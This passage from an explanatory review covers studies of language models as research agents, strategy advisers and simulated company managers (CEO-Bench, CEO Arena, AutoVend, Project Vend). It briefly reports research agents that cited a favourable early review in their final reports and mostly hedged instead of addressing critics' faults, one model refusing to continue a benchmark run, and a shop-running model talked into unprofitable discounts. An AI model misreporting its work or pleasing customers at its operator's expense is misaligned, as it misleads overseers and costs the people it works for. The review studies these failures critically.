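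The best result was 69.4%, close to the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. On the other task, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the best human solution takes 2.1. Some of the gain in accuracy may be luck, because the researchers chose the best idea using the same problems on which they report its score. They acknowledge that they did not test the ideas on other data or at larger scale. Still, the experiment shows that when ideas are easy to test, a model can propose hundreds, most of them mediocre, and keep the few that work, even though plausibility is a poor guide to results.

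Most research questions have no single number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model have changed in character. The agent worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments, and the original authors then reviewed its paper. Kirgis and colleagues preferred them to anonymous conference reviewers, whose verdicts are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would reject about half of the accepted ones.

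The agents did all the engineering, although the team had to patch a bug in the agent software. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early attempts, so the problems arose after the idea stage. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on data with artificial changes, and then argued that the detector it had been asked for could not exist, an argument one of the original authors called a "proof by example".

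The team read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Both agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when their tests failed, which suggests that the model doesn't simply write whatever a reviewer would like to read.

The agents' use of criticism is harder to defend. A second copy of the model reviewed their drafts through fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found most damaging, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents' final reports cited a favorable verdict that the most lenient outside reviewing tool had given an early draft. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The paper attributes this behavior to poor judgment about what good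 research requires, though some of its authors would call it faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of a first approach.

GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, failed in a similar way when it repeated one of the projects, although it used its whole budget in just over two days. The sample was tiny, with only two research questions. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and had co-written the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted it on this kind of work.

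### A narrow range of ideas

Reviewers who read one idea at a time cannot notice that a model keeps proposing similar ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this repetition using 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works it built on and asked nine models to develop a new idea from the titles and abstracts of those works. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the human and model ideas by motivation and method.

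Of the human ideas, 12.1% started from the observation that two lines of work are unconnected, while the share among the models' ideas ranged from 47.1% to 64.2%. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. Still, the models' individual ideas were often respectable. The model that rated the ideas judged Claude Sonnet 4.6 to be about as good as the human papers at identifying specific bottlenecks.

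A proposal to connect two literatures is easy to make plausible because both halves already have published support. The prompt partly encouraged such proposals by instructing the models to look for gaps across the supplied papers. The human ideas came from finished papers, and researchers had usually revised those ideas in response to experiments, while the models' ideas were first drafts. The study measures the variety of ideas, but it cannot show which kind works better because nobody carried out the models' ideas.

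Researchers disagree about whether models are weaker at producing ideas or at developing them. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that AI papers trail human papers by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares models' proposals with human papers in AI research, finds the gap mainly in execution. Its reviewers suspected that AI had written 86% of the models' proposals and 39% of the human papers, so beliefs about authorship may have affected their scores.

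### Predicting which idea will work

If experts cannot predict an idea's results from its written description, the description may not contain enough information. One way to check is to train a model on the results of past ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and recorded which idea in each pair had done better on most of the tests applied to both. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff.

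The trained system picked the better idea in 77% of the pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 did so in about 52% with the same search tool. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times when shown the pair in each order. Independent random guesses would pass that test 25% of the time, so it is somewhat harsh of them to call 52% no better than guessing.

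They also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 researchers, five for each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). An accuracy of 64.4% corresponds to an r of about 0.4 by the formula given earlier for choosing between two plans. Selecting the best researcher on each topic after the results were known raises the human score only to 60%. The researchers were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that did not work, and the system was misled less often.

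So written ideas do contain some information about results, and expert readers miss part of it, though how much is uncertain. The system beat the researchers by only seven pairs, and its training data and main test came from published papers, where failed ideas are rare. A better test used unpublished ideas from the earlier study that supplied the 43 projects. About half of these ideas came from the agent, and each was paired with an existing method. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), and guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

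Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) have since had similar success with a much smaller model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on results from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their test scores. It was 77.1% accurate under the same strict rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. On leaderboards outside language processing, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's. Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to language processing.

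Mule and colleagues also trained versions that had to explain a choice before making it. They rewarded the correct choice and the right format, and one version stopped giving reasons partway through training but still chose well. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version predicted correctly 71% of the time, but it sometimes justified its choice by calling one idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A reader could not have used such explanations to judge which predictions to trust.

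Both projects depended on published AI research for thousands of past comparisons with a known winner. A company choosing between two strategies for entering a foreign market rarely has even one such comparison.

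## Business strategy advice from chatbots

Researchers can seldom score a chatbot's business advice against results, but they can easily apply the third of the four tests, which is to change the facts about a company and see whether the advice changes. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina did this on a large scale in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, published in the management magazine Harvard Business Review in March 2026.

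### Seven either-or choices

In about 15,000 simulations, the researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, seven choices between two directions for a company. The models chose whether the company should differentiate its product or sell a standard one at a low price (commoditization), use technology to help its workers (augmentation) or replace them (automation), and favor the long term or the short term. The other four choices were decentralized or centralized control, small improvements or radical innovation, collaboration or competition, and new opportunities or the existing business.

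The models chose differentiation, augmentation and the long term almost every time. Romasanta and colleagues call this pattern "trendslop", meaning advice that follows management fashion instead of the company's situation. Adding detailed information about the company shifted the recommendations by only about 11%, according to the marketing newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that rewording the request or asking for pros and cons often did not change the models' preference.

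Advice may also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the company, such as the order in which the prompt lists the options. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) distinguishes a model's capacity to reach correct conclusions from the stability of those conclusions when irrelevant cues change. A chatbot can be capable of reaching correct conclusions without reaching them consistently. Users can test for this by asking again with the options in reverse order, and disregard any recommendation that changes.

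When the researchers allowed it, the models often recommended both options. This answer is appealing because it rejects nobody's preferred option. Sometimes it is also right, since a retailer may be able to automate its warehouse and give its shop staff better tools. But a company that can afford only one option has to choose. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a teaching page on the study, advises managers to treat a combined answer as a warning sign and to assess the risks and benefits of each option separately.

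People complained about generic advice before language models existed, but chatbots can give it too. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Large Language Models Can Change the Way We Strategise* describes an informal 2023 comparison in which ChatGPT answered research questions from a strategy conference. ChatGPT often responded to quite different questions by recommending transparent communication, collaboration across departments and a culture of learning.

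### A discount chain

Suppose a discount grocery chain has sales of $100 million a year. It spends $80 million on goods and $17 million on stores and staff, leaving a profit of $3 million. Its customers come for the prices, and a rival across the road sells the same brands. The chain asks a chatbot whether to differentiate or compete on price. The chatbot recommends differentiating with refitted stores, staffed fresh-food counters and a loyalty app, which together would cost $4 million a year.

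The chain keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying for the goods, so it needs $20 million in extra sales, an increase of 20%, to cover the cost of the plan. If sales stay the same, its $3 million profit becomes a $1 million loss. The chain could raise prices to cover the cost, but its customers come for the low prices. Under a duller plan, the chain would install self-service tills and save $1 million a year. That would raise profit by a third with no new customers, or pay for a 1% price cut.

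Now suppose most households near the stores buy their fresh food elsewhere but would buy it from the chain. Sales might then rise by 40%, and the chatbot's plan would be the better one. The decision depends largely on how much the new counters would increase sales. A good adviser would ask for that number, or at least work out the 20% threshold. An experimenter who specified a 5% increase in one prompt and 40% in another would know the right answer to each.

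### Is a fixed preference a mistake?

Many of the questions in the Harvard Business Review study had no right answer without details about the company. Whether a company should favor long-term or short-term growth, for example, depends on how much cash it has. A model that must choose anyway has to fall back on some general preference, and asking it thousands of times measures that preference more precisely without showing that it is wrong. The 11% shift is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the company descriptions gave a good reason to change the answer. It would be about right if they did so in a tenth of cases, but far too small if they did so in half.

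The study also measured no business results, and a fixed preference can be right on average. Suppose differentiation is the better choice for 80% of the companies that ask. A chatbot that always recommends it gives 80% of them the right advice. A consultant who studies each company and reaches the right verdict 75% of the time does slightly worse. When this consultant advises a company against differentiation, the chance that the advice is right is only

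(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43

so the company should probably differentiate anyway. Studying the particular case improves on the general rule only if the adviser does it well enough. Still, the chatbot's recommendation adds nothing for a manager who already knows that most companies should differentiate, and it misleads every company in the other 20%, including the discount chain. Any advantage also shrinks if the company's rivals ask the same chatbot.

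The names of the options may explain part of the result. According to Rogelberg, the researchers think that models learn the good and bad associations of words from their training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" outdated. Few managers would call their strategy "commoditization", but many would gladly call it "cost leadership". A model that rejects "commoditization" but accepts "cost leadership" is reacting to the word, and its view of cheap standard products may be reasonable. Rewording the rest of the prompt can't reveal this if the option names stay the same. The renaming test from the formal puzzles would help, with each option described in neutral terms.

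Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing business questions that have a correct answer. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, used a standard one, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing the demand and can't return what is left over. In the simplest version, where leftover stock is worthless, the most profitable order is the quantity q for which

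P(demand ≤ q) = (price − cost) / price

If a newspaper costs $1 and sells for $4, the right-hand side is 0.75. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 copies, the seller should order 75. People tend to order too few high-margin goods and too many low-margin ones. Liu and colleagues found that the models made the same mistake. The models also adjusted their orders to recent demand considerably more than people do, which is another mistake if each day's demand is independent of the last. Some models built for efficiency did better than more complex ones. The results suggest that giving a model explicit rules reduces the errors.

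*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar control to another fashionable answer. Models tend to rank AI above other plausible options when people ask what to study or invest in. In one experiment, models estimate salaries for jobs that are identical except for the title, so any difference between the estimates can only come from the title.

### Models as judges of business plans

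A chatbot can also rate plans that other people have written. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' rankings of business models, or descriptions of how a company will make money, with those of human experts. One sample contained 60 AI-generated business models, and the other contained 60 competition entries. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined many of them across different language models, prompts and assigned roles, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'. Combining evaluations cancels errors that vary from one to the next, but doesn't remove any bias they all share.

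*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and concluded that models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. The models' scores for start-up pitches correlated at 0.52 with venture capitalists' scores. Agreement with experts is weak evidence that a model's judgments are right, because the experts may be wrong too. For the 43 research projects, experts' advance ratings predicted the later scores very poorly, so a model that matched those experts perfectly would have predicted the scores just as poorly.

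*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a working paper, compared predictions by models and people with the amounts that projects actually raised. It used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps pay for products before they reach the market. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 condensed each project's page into a summary of about 500 words, leaving out the project's name and the money raised so far. For every pair of projects, presented in both orders, each model then predicted which would raise more money.

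Each of 346 managers made three of the same comparisons. Three investors ranked all the projects on camera without any software. All three were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA program who had previously worked in fields such as banking and consulting. The researchers registered all the predictions before the fundraising closed. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926.

| Who ranked the projects | Correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by top five picks, as a share of the true top five's |
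|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers together | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The first column is a direct estimate of r, and 0.74 is far higher than any value from the research ideas. Gemini's advantage over people is less certain, because it was the best of about twenty models on these particular projects and the p-value for its lead over the best investor is 0.063. The managers made only two or three judgments per pair of projects, but they still found most of the money because they recognized the few big successes. Luck doesn't fully explain the top models' results, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best in a second sample of 26 projects, though the correlations were somewhat lower. Claude models ranked near the bottom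 of the models in the first sample despite high scores on common benchmarks, so general ability doesn't guarantee skill at this task.

A Kickstarter project raises money when many people read about it and like what they read, so the amount raised is a real outcome but depends heavily on how plausible the pitch is. A model that has learned what appeals to readers could predict that amount well even if it couldn't predict whether the product can be built or whether the company will survive. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that fundraising is an incomplete measure of a venture's performance. Most strategic decisions also depend on how competitors react and how well the company carries out its plan, which the researchers list among the things their test leaves out.

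Even so, the result limits what we can conclude from the Harvard Business Review study, because a model could not have ranked 30 unfamiliar projects this well without using their descriptions. GPT-5 and Gemini took part in both studies, although not necessarily in the same versions. The Harvard Business Review study asked for a choice between two general directions, while the ranking study asked for a prediction about two detailed proposals. A manager will probably get more from a chatbot by describing two specific plans and asking which would bring in more money by a given date than by asking whether to differentiate.

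### A trial with business owners in Kenya

The most direct evidence on whether chatbot advice makes money comes from a 2023 trial of an old model, GPT-4. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which involved 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. A random half got free use of a GPT-4 assistant over WhatsApp, and the other half got business training guides, which owners in such studies rarely use. The researchers told the assistant what kind of businesses it would be advising, so that it would suggest, for example, an informal savings group rather than venture capital. It usually gave three to five suggestions per question. The owners reported their revenue and profit three times before the trial and four times over the following two months, and the researchers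 combined these figures into one index of performance.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect (0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). But the researchers had preregistered a comparison of owners whose businesses had been performing above and below the median, and the effect differed between the two groups. In the final journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made the weaker businesses perform nearly 10% worse and may have improved the stronger ones' performance by more than 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger, with a p-value of 0.007 in the 2024 version, compared with 0.07 for the gain.

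Owners of stronger and weaker businesses asked similar questions and got similar answers. A program trained to identify an owner's group from their messages was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The groups differed in which of the roughly two dozen suggestions they acted on. Among owners of weaker businesses without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Owners of stronger businesses more often described changes specific to their trade. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

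Cutting prices is plausible advice for almost any shop, but it can be expensive. Before the trial, the average business took in about 41,000 shillings a month and kept about 19,600 as profit, according to Otis and colleagues' appendix. If such a business lowers its prices by 10% and sells no more than before, it loses about 4,100 shillings a month, or about a fifth of its profit.

This explanation rests on an exploratory analysis of what the owners wrote, so it is less certain than the difference in performance. The owners reported their own revenue and profit, which makes the figures noisy. Most of the changes were easy to reverse, and the surveys ended after two months, too soon to show the result of a strategic decision. The trial does show that one set of suggestions can contain both profitable and harmful ones, each with a fluent explanation. The owners chose which suggestions to follow,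 and those whose businesses most needed help chose worse.

A newer model would probably make fewer poor suggestions, and it might rank the rest instead of leaving the choice to the owner. To do that well, it would need to know the business. The Kenyan assistant learned about each shop only from the messages its owner sent, and an owner who doesn't realize a fact matters won't mention it. The lock company likewise could not have told the chatbot about an insurers' list it had never heard of.

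## Simulated companies run by models for hundreds of days

The Kenyan trial followed its businesses for only two months. In a simulation, researchers can run a company for a year or more, then replay the same period with a different manager. This allows the fourth test, in which a model competes with a simple rule while results accumulate. In 2026, researchers ran this test on a simulated software firm, a simulated market of eight competing firms and a simulated network of vending machines.

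### A software firm with a million dollars

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts models in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by monthly subscription. The model starts with $1 million and no customers, and runs the company for up to 500 simulated days. Its score is the cash it has at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

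The agent runs the firm by writing Python programs that can call 34 tools. These tools set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, pay for development and support, add server capacity, order market research and negotiate with large customers. The programs can also search a database of 19 tables, which cover subscriptions, cancellations, support tickets and other records. The agent can take as many steps as it likes before moving on to the next week. After it moves on, it can no longer see its earlier work, except for a memory file that it writes for itself.

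The simulated market has 26 groups of customers, and each customer has a separate budget and standard of quality. The agent can't see these or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. Meanwhile, competitors improve their products, the economy rises and falls, and customers gradually become more demanding.

### What follows a price rise

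Suppose the agent raises the monthly price from $25 to $30. For each customer, the simulator has a curve that gives the lowest quality the customer will accept at each price. The curve slopes upward, so a higher price lowers the customer's surplus even though the product hasn't changed:

surplus today = perceived quality − quality required at today's price

Satisfaction follows the surplus with a delay:

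satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × surplus today

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how long customers remember earlier days. If λ were 0.9, about half of the fall in satisfaction would have happened after a week.

Customers pay monthly and decide on their billing day whether to stay, so cancellations are spread over several weeks. Dissatisfied customers also open more support tickets, and unresolved tickets lower the quality they perceive. These customers damage the firm's reputation every day, each cancellation damages it further, and the damage spreads to related customer groups. Reputation multiplies the number of prospects that advertising brings in, so the same budget now brings in fewer. When a competitor next improves its product, every customer requires higher quality, and some who had barely accepted the new price also leave.

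The first month's results can be misleading, as an invented example shows. The firm has 3,000 customers and takes in $75,000 a month. Each month it loses 300 customers for reasons unrelated to price and replaces them through advertising. After the price rise, 10% of customers cancel, but the other 2,700 pay $30 each, so revenue rises to $81,000. If the damage to its reputation then cuts new arrivals from 300 to 210 a month, the firm loses a net 90 customers a month. Three months later it has 2,430 customers and takes in $72,900. By then a new competitor or a weak economy could explain the falling sales just as well, and the database doesn't record the cause.

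### Sixteen models and a fixed rule

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and compared them with a rule-based baseline. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best run with more than the starting $1 million, and no model matched the baseline. The table shows the baseline and a selection of the models.

| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
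|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt by day 59 | 3 |

Best runs flatter the models. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs.

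These figures come from the July 2026 revision of the study. In the first version, a month earlier, the top three models beat the rule rather than trailing it. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, Claude Fable 5 reached $47.15 million in that version, Claude Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million, while the rule scored the same $15.76 million as in the revision. The revised paper does not explain why the models' scores fell so far. The simulation may have changed in parts that the rule doesn't use, such as discounts or negotiations with large customers. In the first version, one of Fable 5's three runs also ended when the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two. Without an explanation for the drop, it would be unwise to put much weight on whether the best models beat the rule.

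### Good forecasts and poor decisions

The strongest models analysed their firms with some skill. On day 231 of its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that grouped customers by plan and by how long ago they had joined, then counted how many in each group had cancelled when their latest bill came due. All 10,613 customers in one group had cancelled, compared with 20 of 680 in another. The program used these rates to forecast the following week's subscription revenue at about $142,000.

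Opus 4.8 mostly used these figures to predict how much money was still to come, when a manager could have used them to ask why one group stayed and the other left. Its company grew quickly at first, but then the model became passive and just collected the remaining revenue, and its customers fell to zero partway through the run. Running a firm down isn't always a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol also had no customers by day 420, but it had grown even faster beforehand and ended with nearly five times as much cash as Opus 4.8.

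On day 469, when the firm had $12.59 million in cash, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast how much it would have at the end of the run under several assumptions about how many customers would stay. Its central estimate was $12.60 million, and the run ended with $12.63 million. The forecast had little room to be wrong, because even the worst week the model considered would have cost the firm only about 1% of its cash. The decisions that made the money came much earlier. By day 30, Fable 5 had spent the firm's cash down to about $626,000 on product development, advertising and capacity, and the returns came later.

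Claude Opus 4.7 rarely took that kind of risk. It repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and it had $71,000 left at the end of its best run. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 avoided bankruptcy in all three runs but never got back to $1 million. A decision to save money is easy to defend in any single week, but a firm with few customers keeps paying its fixed costs throughout the 500 days.

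Chen and colleagues looked for habits that separate strong models from weak ones. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put more of their advertising money into the best channel for each customer group than random choice would have. They also predicted their cash four weeks ahead more accurately and used the word "if" more often in their notes, a crude measure of planning. With only five models in the comparison, it's hard to say which of these habits mattered. The differences in product development are easier to interpret. Competitors copy general improvements quickly but find it harder to copy improvements made for one customer group. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on these targeted improvements, Opus 4.8 spent 51%, and Grok 4.20 spent 11%.

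### How the rule was chosen

The fixed rule offers three plans at $12, $25 and $55 and never changes the prices. It picks one customer group and spends $6,000 a day, or 97% of its development money, improving the product for that group. The other $200 a day goes to general improvements. From day 20, it also spends $750 a day on advertising to the group. It spends more on operations as the number of subscribers grows, and moves server capacity up or down one level a week to match recent use. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops spending on development and advertising. The rule is simple but risky, since it would use up most of its $1 million in about 130 days if no customers came.

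The rule had two advantages over the models. First, Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it and reported the best one, testing them all on the same random seed that the models faced. Each model had three attempts. If the results followed a bell curve, the best of 24 would on average be 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three only 0.85. Second, the rule buys advertising on the most effective channel for its customers, which it looks up in a table inside the simulator. The models had to work out the best channel from their sales.

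So the result is evidence that steady investment in one group of customers is profitable in this market, but much weaker evidence that a newcomer should have found that policy in one attempt. The rule also isn't an especially high standard. Chen and colleagues estimate that a manager could end with up to about $2.2 billion, so the rule and the best model each earned less than 1% of what may be possible. That estimate is very rough, since it assumes that every customer group stays for the whole run and then halves the total to allow for practical difficulties.

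### Eight firms in one market

NovaMind's competitors follow a program, but real competitors respond to each other's decisions. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has models compete directly. Eight firms each start with $500,000 in cash and the same inventory, and sell to the same customers for 500 simulated days. Every week, each manager sets prices, orders, budgets and investments without seeing the other firms' accounts. A firm's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its inventory, minus what it had at the start.

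The researchers tested eight models and a rule as managers, leaving a different one of the nine out of each line-up. They ran each of the nine line-ups with three random seeds, for a total of 27 runs and 24 results per manager. Leaving one manager out also lets them compare a model with the rule when each runs the same firm against the same seven competitors.

| Manager | Average score | Own gain from replacing the rule | Combined effect on the seven competitors |
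|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +117 | +116 | +350 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98 | +132 | −221 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8 | +23 | +134 |
| Rule | −47 | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | +14 | −98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | +109 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −131 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −180 |

All amounts are in thousands of dollars. GPT-6 Astra's average gain was about 23% of its firm's starting value. Five models did worse than the rule on average, and 145 of the 216 firms lost money, though only 16 went bankrupt. In two repeats with one of the seeds, the overall ranking stayed much the same, but Qwen's average was sometimes below zero. The middle of the ranking is uncertain because DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse than the rule on average but slightly better in the direct comparison.

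The rule had less of an advantage here than in CEO-Bench. Yan and colleagues chose it in a separate search over 75 simulated markets without any models. Those markets had nine firms. The main runs had eight, which gave each firm somewhat more room, and nobody checked whether the same rule is still the best one. The models' scores also depend partly on how reliably they use the software, because a firm continues with its old decisions if its manager doesn't submit new ones in time.

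The last column shows why it's hard to evaluate a company's plan separately from its competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the rule slightly more than GPT-6 Astra did, but Sol's competitors lost more than it gained. Competitors did better with Astra in the market than with the rule. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity and sold more, while Astra repeatedly trimmed unsold stock and unused capacity. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that Sol took customers from its competitors, whereas Astra's presence led competitors to spend less. Establishing the cause would take further experiments. They measured 56 effects of one model on another, and only four were fairly stable from run to run.

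### Twenty vending machines

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a vending machine business for 180 days. An agent starts with 40,000 yuan and stocks 20 machines in places such as factories, offices and housing estates, choosing from 1,372 products. Orders take about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. Products expire after 30 or 90 days. The score is final cash plus unexpired stock, valued at cost.

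The rule uses the newsvendor formula, which models failed to follow in the ordering experiment by Liu and colleagues. It estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, calculates how much stock to hold, and restocks the machines weekly. It keeps products that sell and tries small price changes. It uses only information that was also available to the models, without the kind of inside knowledge that helped the rule in CEO-Bench.

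| Manager | Final assets, in thousands of yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Rule | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

The models' figures are averages of three runs. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule in all three, and the other four models never did, although every run made a profit. GPT-6.1 Sol chose its products well and kept its machines well filled, but it set poor prices. The researchers estimate that better prices would have earned it about 30 yuan more per machine per day, or roughly 109,000 yuan over the whole run.

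The other models made basic mistakes. In one run, Kimi K3 planned 49 deliveries to its machines based on the warehouse's total stock of 4,701 units. The simulator rejected all 49 because the warehouse had too little of the particular products. In another run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, even though it already had 2,158 units of one of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all days.

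The model repeated some mistakes after correcting them. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash requested four deliveries of four units each when the warehouse had only three. It then sent the three units to one machine, a sensible correction. Five days later it made the same four requests and the same correction. Shi and colleagues found that in 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, though they caution that conditions had also changed by then.

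### Suppliers who believe promises

In Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation from Andon Labs, an agent runs a single vending machine and a language model writes the suppliers' replies. Chen and colleagues report that in the second version, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over a simulated year. They criticise the design because the simulated supplier can reward promises that no real supplier would accept. For example, the agent might ask for half price now and promise to order ten times as much next month. If the model playing the supplier agrees because the promise sounds plausible, the agent's profit goes up whether or not it ever places the larger order.

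Chen and colleagues avoid most of this by calculating customers' decisions from fixed formulas. One exception is the simulated social network, where a judge scores how each customer group reacts to the agent's posts, and the score affects how many new customers arrive.

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money in its first month. Staff talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too ready to agree to requests. In December 2025, the company reported that weeks with a loss had become rare after it introduced newer models, better tools and a procedure for checking costs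 and delivery times before quoting a price. Staff could still talk the model into bad deals. Most of the customers worked at Anthropic and enjoyed testing the shop's limits, so an ordinary shop would probably face fewer such attempts.

### Wrong target or too little skill

The discounts in Project Vend look like the effect of a wrong target, because the model gave up profit to please the person it was talking to. The simulations offer less opportunity for this, since the score is an amount of money and no reader rates the model's plans along the way. A model could still carry over habits from being trained for approval, but most of its mistakes in the simulations don't look like attempts to please anyone.

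The models' mistakes in AutoVend are signs of too little skill rather than a wrong target. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept too little stock on its shelves, Kimi K3 bought products it couldn't sell, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent people out too often. Mistakes from a wrong target should lean toward what readers like, but these went in several directions, and a delivery plan for goods that aren't in the warehouse wouldn't impress a reader.

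The caution in CEO-Bench is harder to classify. Several models cut costs after a setback, perhaps because this sounds responsible or because they failed to see that more investment would pay off. Other models went bankrupt by spending too much. Newer models now beat the rules in two of the three simulations. This fits an increase in skill, but their developers may also have given them a better target by training them on long tasks with checked results.

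Another possibility is that a model works out a good policy and then doesn't stick to it. Unlike a fixed rule, an agent decides again every week, sometimes with only its own notes to show why it chose its current course. GLM's repeated delivery requests suggest this kind of problem. Researchers could easily test for it by asking a model at the end of a run to write down the best fixed rule it can, then running that rule without the model. If the rule earned more than the model had, the model was able to produce a good policy but applied it inconsistently.

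Some of the weakness also comes from the surrounding software. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two software development tools, both models took fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. A low score may therefore reflect the tools as much as the model's judgment.

### From simulations to real firms

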